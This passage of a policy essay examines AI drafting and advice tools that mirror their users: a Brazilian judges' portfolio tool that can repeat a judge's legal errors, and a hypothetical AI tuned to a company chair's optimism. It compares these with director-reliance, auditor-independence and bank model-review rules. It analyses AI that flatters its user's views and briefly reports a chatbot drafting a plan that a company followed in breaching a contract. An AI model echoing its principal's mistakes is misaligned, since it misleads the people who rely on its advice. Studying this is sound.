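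The court has considered a feature that might catch this mistake. In August 2025, Haab told the committee about a planned add-on that would check precedents and alert users to more recent ones. If a higher court had ruled on who must prove what, the alert would show the judge a standard from outside the portfolio. The 2026 manual does not describe such a feature.

### The law clerk's objection

Law clerks already write in their judge's voice. A good clerk studies the judge's old rulings, picks up favourite phrases and drafts something the judge could have written. The clerk depends on the judge for the job and later a reference, much as a staff officer depends on a commander, but has also read other judges' rulings and will not make all of the judge's mistakes.

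In the refund case, a clerk might open the statute to cite it properly, notice the problem and ask the judge about it. The judge might still insist on the old approach, but would know that someone had read the law differently. Not every clerk would speak up. A new one who found the same paragraph in 20 rulings might well assume that the judge knew best.

A language model may have more accurate information about the refund rule than the clerk does, but its task is to follow the chosen ruling. A developer could have the model list any conflict between that ruling and current law before drafting, and a court could test this by putting an outdated rule in a sample portfolio.

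The Los Angeles court told CalMatters that it holds the AI drafting tool Learned Hand to the same standards as law clerks and research attorneys, which it listed as accurate research, sound analysis, neutral writing and reliable work. Accurate research should include noticing when a judge has the law wrong, but the court can check for this only if it tests the tool on samples that contain mistakes.

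The software may also make assistants less likely to object. At the August 2025 meeting, the TJRJ committee approved ASSIS courses for judges' assistants, starting with those whose judges had already taken the course. An assistant who once drafted from the case file may now begin with text based on the judge's own ruling. Objecting to that text may mean telling the judge that a published ruling was wrong, which is more awkward than proposing a different first draft.

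### Reasons, opposing lawyers and appeal

Unlike a job applicant whom a mirroring tool ranked low, the customer can point to the judge's mistake in writing, and anyone who knows the refund rule can see that the ruling reversed it. Mistakes about evidence are harder to expose. A judge who habitually distrusts tenants may get drafts stating that a tenant's testimony was "unconvincing", and a reader who was not in the courtroom can hardly prove otherwise.

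Writing reasons can also help judges correct themselves, because they sometimes find that a result that seemed right is impossible to justify on paper. A tool that supplies fluent reasons on demand makes this discovery less likely, especially if it writes them before the judge has stated a result.

Opposing lawyers give the judge another view without being asked. The customer's lawyer has a strong incentive to find the correct rule, and in Los Angeles a tentative ruling lets both sides challenge a draft while the judge can still change it. This protection is weaker in small-claims courts, where people often appear without a lawyer. It could also fail if the judge reads only a summary that is based on the old ruling's context and omits a new argument.

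If lawyers knew which earlier ruling the draft had followed, they could argue more effectively by pointing out how the new case differs. Neither Resolution 615 nor the Los Angeles policy requires a judge to tell them. Naming the ruling would take one line and be much more useful than a general notice that AI had helped.

An appeal sends the case to someone the first judge does not control. But if a tenth of the 600 customers appeal and all of them win, 540 are still R$2,000 short, and for many of them that sum is not worth appealing over. The 60 reversals help future customers only if the judge removes the overturned rulings from the portfolio. The court could do part of this automatically by flagging any portfolio ruling that a higher court has overturned.

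Appeal judges can also use ASSIS with their own portfolios, so the software does not pass the first judge's mistake on to them, although the underlying language model could introduce the same error at both levels. Appeals are also better at correcting a wrong legal rule than a low estimate of distress, because appeal judges tend to defer more to the first judge on amounts.

### Consistent with whom?

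Consistency is the best argument for these tools. People with the same claim should get the same result, and a judge who decides hundreds of cases a month cannot remember them all. A tool that finds the three most similar rulings can stop a judge from awarding R$10,000 on Monday and R$3,000 for the same injury on Friday. When a judge's usual approach is lawful, drawing on it is good practice.

But a personal portfolio of past rulings makes each judge more consistent without making judges agree with each other. Suppose Judge A misapplies the refund rule and orders double refunds in only 20% of the cases that deserve one, while Judge B orders them in 90%. With the tool, Judge A would almost never order a double refund in these cases, and Judge B would almost always order one.

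| | Judge A's double refunds | Judge B's double refunds | Two identical cases before Judge A end differently | Identical cases before A and B end differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20% | 90% | 32% | 74% |
| With personal portfolios | 2% | 98% | 4% | 96% |

These numbers are invented, but the effect occurs whenever a tool strengthens the tendencies of two judges who lean in opposite directions. Customers who appear before Judge A are now treated more equally, but almost none of them get what the law entitles them to. Without the tool, Judge A sometimes departed from habit, which helped one customer in five.

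A shared portfolio would narrow the gap between judges. Resolution 615 encourages something similar. It classes software that detects departures from a court's usual decisions as low-risk if the court uses it internally to make its case law more uniform. But one bad ruling in a shared portfolio could mislead every judge who uses it. An anonymous Los Angeles judge who spoke to CalMatters feared "a one-size-fits-all style of justice" if software drafted decisions on prisoners' claims of racial bias. Courts could reduce these risks by sharing only rulings that have survived an appeal and leaving each judge to assess the evidence.

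Shlomo Klapper, Learned Hand's founder, does not claim that the company's software is free of bias, but argues that people can test it, "and that is the benefit over humans". This is a good argument, but Learned Hand had not published its test results by May 2026, and the TJRJ does not appear to have published any evaluation of how ASSIS affects rulings. The share of drafts that judges change would be as ambiguous as the override rate is for loans. Appeal courts' decisions would be better evidence. Rio could compare how often appeal courts overturned the same judges before and after they began using ASSIS, and how far apart different judges' awards were in similar cases.

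## Directors, auditors and banks: rules that say when an advisor must be independent

Appeal judges are useful partly because the first judge did not choose them. Some older rules for company directors, auditors and banks apply a similar idea to people who give or check advice. These rules regulate who may advise or check, as well as the person who decides, but they differ a lot in how much independence they require.

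### Relying on an expert in Delaware

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts decide much of what US directors owe their shareholders. Under the business judgment rule, those courts presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder who accuses them of carelessness must prove gross negligence. Uebler (2010), in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware’s General Corporation Law*, cites a judge's explanation for this leniency. Directors who own few shares gain little when a risky project succeeds but could owe the whole loss if it fails, so fear of lawsuits would make them avoid risks shareholders want them to take.

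Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* also gives directors a defence: they are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees or board committees. The defence also covers good-faith reliance on outside experts if the director reasonably believes the matter is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) calls good faith the most important and trickiest requirement.

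The section does not mention independence. Directors may rely on a finance chief whose bonus depends on the deal under discussion, much as a commander may rely on a legal adviser under their command.

*Brehm v. Eisner* (2000) shows how much the defence can cover. Disney hired Michael Ovitz as president in 1995 and parted with him about 14 months later, on terms that shareholders valued at more than $140 million. Graef Crystal, a pay consultant who had advised the board on the contract, later said of the severance cost that "nobody quantified this and I wish we had". Delaware's Supreme Court, in an opinion by Chief Justice Veasey, presumed that the directors had properly relied on Crystal and held that his hindsight did not rebut the presumption. The court let the shareholders revise their complaint, but the directors won at trial in 2005 and on appeal in 2006.

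Veasey gave examples of what shareholders could prove to defeat the defence:

- The directors did not in fact rely on the expert.
- They did not rely in good faith.
- They did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's competence.
- They were to blame for a careless choice of expert.
- They overlooked something so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert said.
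- Their decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud.

### When the advisor has a stake

A conflict of interest does not automatically disqualify an advisor. Boards routinely pay investment banks a fee that depends on closing the deal, which gives the banks a reason to recommend it. But a board that fails to look for conflicts may not have relied reasonably on its advisor.

RBC, a bank, advised the ambulance company Rural/Metro on its sale to a private equity firm while hoping to earn further fees by lending to the buyer. Valihura (2015), in *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Jervis*, upheld a ruling that RBC had aided and abetted the directors' breaches of duty and owed about $76 million. The law firm Skadden (2014) had warned that an earlier decision in the case left "a zone of inadequate protection" even for conscientious directors.

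Boards can also accept figures they do not understand. Justia's *In re PLX Technology Inc. Stockholders Litigation* describes how managers at a chip company prepared new, much lower financial projections before a sale. The directors asked why the numbers had changed, never got an answer, and still let their bank use them. The bank called the lower projections its "Base Case", while the buyer called them a "downside case". The label matters because treating a lower forecast as the base case makes the same offer look more generous.

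According to Uebler, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, allows the defence of relying on an expert only for directors who have no personal stake in the deal and are accused of carelessness. Uebler argues that the statute contains no such limit, and that directors with a personal stake who relied on the expert reasonably and in good faith should also escape liability, as long as the unfair part of the deal arose from the expert's advice.

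### Can software be an expert?

An article on the legal site Mondaq argues that AI is not a "person" who can exercise professional judgement or take legal responsibility, so a board has to rely on the people who use and validate it. An article on JD Supra raises the same issue under California's statute, which lists whose reports a director may rely on.

The Delaware statute requires every director to be a "natural person", but section 141(e) refers to "any other person", and boards already rely on firms such as investment banks. A software company is also a legal person, so a director could arguably present the AI's output as the vendor's report. The vendor would probably object, because software contracts often disclaim responsibility for decisions customers make with the product. It would be safer for a finance officer to check the AI's analysis and present it to the board as the officer's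 own.

Oxford Law Blogs (2026) says that reliance on vendors must be informed and that boards should reassess it from time to time. Boards would need to reassess a tool that adapts to its user more often than most, because a product they chose carefully in January may give different advice by June.

As of mid-May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a claim that a board failed to oversee AI risk (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, asks whether AI radically changes the law on board decisions or is just another new tool.

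Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that courts defer to boards because they assume a human judgement lies behind each decision, and that this can no longer be taken for granted when algorithms shape the outcome. An advisor that mirrors the director fits this argument awkwardly, because it leaves the director's own judgement in place but removes the outside information that judges also expect a board to have.

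In a recent Delaware case, an executive turned to a chatbot after a colleague's warning. The South Korean games company Krafton had bought a studio for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if sales were high enough. In 2025 Krafton forecast that the extra payment would be about $192 million, and its chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared looking like a "pushover". A senior colleague warned him that firing the studio's leaders for cause would probably not cancel the payment and could bring lawsuits.

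According to Will (2026) in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.*, Kim then asked ChatGPT, which also answered that the payment would be difficult to cancel. But the chatbot later drafted a strategy in case no deal was reached, and Krafton followed most of it, locking the studio out of its own publishing platform. The court found that Krafton had breached the contract, and it reinstated the studio's head.

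This was a contract case, so the court did not consider section 141(e). The chatbot gave Kim the same unwelcome answer as the colleague had, so it did not simply mirror Kim's views. It went along with Kim only by helping with the plan once Kim asked how to proceed. Kim also admitted deleting some relevant chat logs. A director who did that would find it hard to prove that they had relied carefully on an AI's advice.

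### Auditors may not check their own work

Auditors face much stricter rules than directors' advisors. A company pays its auditor, but investors and lenders depend on the auditor's opinion of the company's accounts. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000, the year before Enron collapsed. Congress tightened the rules in 2002 through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

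Under Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt the auditor's ability to judge objectively and impartially. The SEC considers whether a relationship gives the auditor a shared or conflicting interest with the client, makes the auditor the client's manager or advocate, or has the auditor audit their own work.

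The rule also bans specific ties between auditors and clients. Auditors may not own shares in the client, take a fee that depends on the result or keep the client's books. In most cases, they also may not value its assets or design its financial software. The lead partner must hand the audit to another partner after five years. At listed companies, a committee of independent directors hires and oversees the auditor, so managers do not choose who reviews their figures.

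The EU has similar bans for listed companies, banks and insurers. It also limits an auditor's fees for permitted non-audit services to 70% of its average audit fees over the previous three years. These companies must generally change audit firms after ten years, although member states may allow longer. The EU's audit directive lists self-interest, self-review and familiarity among the threats to independence.

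These rules mainly require institutional independence. The ban on self-review also protects independence of error, because an accountant who valued a factory wrongly in March will probably accept the same valuation when auditing the accounts in December. Auditors also need some independence of values, since they must apply accounting standards rather than the client's view of how cautious the accounts should be.

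Regulators can enforce the bans without proving that a tie influenced an opinion. An audit partner who owns shares in the client breaks the rule even if the audit was good. The same approach would work for AI oversight. Regulators could check the training records to see whether a screening tool learned from a recruiter's decisions, which is quicker than running a study to prove that the two make correlated errors.

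### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use statistical models to price loans, estimate losses and flag suspicious payments. In 2011, US regulators told banks, in guidance known as SR 11-7, to subject these models to "effective challenge" by objective, informed people. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea, defining it as "critical analysis conducted by objective experts" who evaluate a model's risks and bring about appropriate changes throughout its life. Challengers need expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. The last condition would help in other fields too, because a reviewer who finds a fault but cannot get it fixed is of little use.

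The guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it gives more weight to the rigour of a review than to the reviewers' place in the organisation.

Generative and agentic AI are outside its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". So a scoring model fitted to one loan officer's past decisions could be covered, but a chatbot that agrees with that officer is not. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

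Effective challenge concerns the people who check a model and does not require the model to be independent of the banker who uses it. Other parts of the guidance would help to reveal when a model mirrors the banker. Banks should compare a model's output with actual outcomes, and the Federal Reserve recommends this as a way to evaluate expert judgement when a model relies heavily on such judgement. For a model fitted to one loan officer's decisions, the comparison would show how many approved borrowers defaulted, but not how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

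The guidance also warns that models sharing assumptions or data may fail together. The same warning applies when a bank counts an officer and a model trained on that officer as two checks. The guidance expects managers to question a model particularly when its results are unexpected, but a model that mirrors the decision-maker seldom produces unexpected results.

| | Section 141(e) | Auditor rules | Bank guidance |
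|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional independence | Not required, though an ignored conflict can undermine the defence | Required, between auditor and client | "Sufficient" independence for those who challenge a model |
| Independence of error | Not required | Partly, through the ban on self-review | Partly, through comparison with real outcomes and attention to shared assumptions |
| Independence of values | Not required, beyond professional competence | Partly, through accounting standards | Partly, through the demand for objectivity |
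| How it is tested | In court, usually after a loss | By a list of banned ties and a reasonable investor's view | By the bank's own reviewers |

### A merger that suits the chair

Suppose the chair of a company worth $1 billion wants it to merge with a rival. If the merger works, the shareholders' stake will be worth $1.5 billion, and if it fails, $400 million. On average, they gain only if the chance of success is above 54.5%.

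The chair consults an AI that a vendor has tuned to the chair's appetite for risk. The chair accepts even odds, so the AI recommends any merger with at least a 50% chance of success. The table compares this AI with a neutral advisor and with a version that has also learned the chair's optimism from past deals.

| Advisor | Reported chance of success | Lowest chance it accepts | Advice | Average value implied by its report |
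|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 52% | 54.5% | Reject | $972 million |
| Tuned to the chair's appetite for risk | 52% | 50% | Approve | $972 million |
| Tuned, and also as optimistic as the chair | 60% | 50% | Approve | $1,060 million |

The version tuned only for risk mirrors the chair's values. If its report includes the 52% estimate, the other directors can see that the merger loses $28 million on average and decide whether to gamble. The business judgment rule gives them a lot of freedom to make that choice. The optimistic version also mirrors the chair's factual beliefs. Its 60% estimate changes the expected loss to an expected gain of $60 million, and the other directors would have no reason to suspect that the estimate came from the chair.

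The board approves the merger on the advice of the optimistic version, and the merger fails. When shareholders sue, the chair pleads reliance on expert advice. Even if the court accepts that software can be an expert, the shareholders could use several of Veasey's arguments. They could argue that the chair had already decided and did not rely on the AI, or that the AI's competence was in predicting the chair, not in valuing companies. If the chair picked this product because it tended to agree, they could also challenge both that choice and the chair's good faith.

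The other directors have a better defence. If nobody told them about the tuning, they may have honestly believed they were reading an outside analysis. That defence is weaker if they approved the merger without learning how the AI reached 60%, much as the chip company's directors accepted the lower projections without the explanation they had asked for.

Even without the defence, the chair might not have to pay damages. The business judgment rule would still apply, and Delaware lets companies excuse directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. The shareholders would probably have to show that the chair knew the advice was worthless as a check.

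### Why advice can excuse a decision

Relying on advice can excuse a director because the advice came from someone else. A lawyer or valuer knows things the director does not, and it would be unfair to make the director the "guarantor" of work that only a specialist can assess. The specialist also has a reputation to lose and can sometimes be sued, as RBC was, so shareholders may still have someone to hold responsible when the director is excused.

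Neither reason for excusing a director who relies on an expert applies to an AI that returns the director's own judgement, because the AI adds no knowledge on the point in dispute and cannot pay damages. Even Uebler's generous reading of section 141(e) would not protect the chair, because the fault must arise from the expert's advice, and here the fault started with the chair.

Supporters of mirroring should mostly welcome this result. They argue that the accountable person stays responsible when the advisor reflects them. If so, the chair cannot use the AI's agreement to share the blame. A company could record in its minutes that the AI was tuned to the chair and that its recommendation counts as the chair's own view.

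### Is the problem only money?

A serious objection to drawing lessons for AI from these rules is that they largely target financial conflicts of interest. Enron's auditor stood to lose millions in fees by objecting, and RBC wanted to lend to the buyer. A tuned model owns no shares and earns no bonus when a merger closes, so by that measure it is more independent than many of the bankers who advise boards.

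The auditor rules partly answer this objection. An accountant who keeps a company's books for free still may not audit them, and a lead audit partner must rotate off however small the fee. The rules exist because people tend to overlook their own mistakes and grow comfortable with familiar clients, even when money is not the reason. A model tuned to a director has much the same problem as an auditor reviewing their own work.

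The vendor may also have a financial interest. If customers prefer advice that agrees with them, they will renew an agreeable product more often. An auditor who fears losing a client faces similar pressure, although the vendor gains from the customer's satisfaction rather than from any particular merger.

The objection is stronger when it comes to purpose. An auditor gives an opinion for outsiders who cannot inspect the accounts themselves, whereas a director's advisor mainly helps the director. People may hire advisors who share their outlook, and a board that wants to take more risk than its rivals does not need an advisor who disapproves. The audit rules therefore give little reason to object to an AI that applies the chair's appetite for risk to honest estimates.

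The rules for auditors are a better model than the rules for directors when a decision affects people who had no say in choosing the decision-maker. Shareholders elect directors and can vote them out or sell their shares. A rejected job applicant or a family sheltering in a warehouse can do neither, and depends on a check by someone else, much as an investor depends on an audit.
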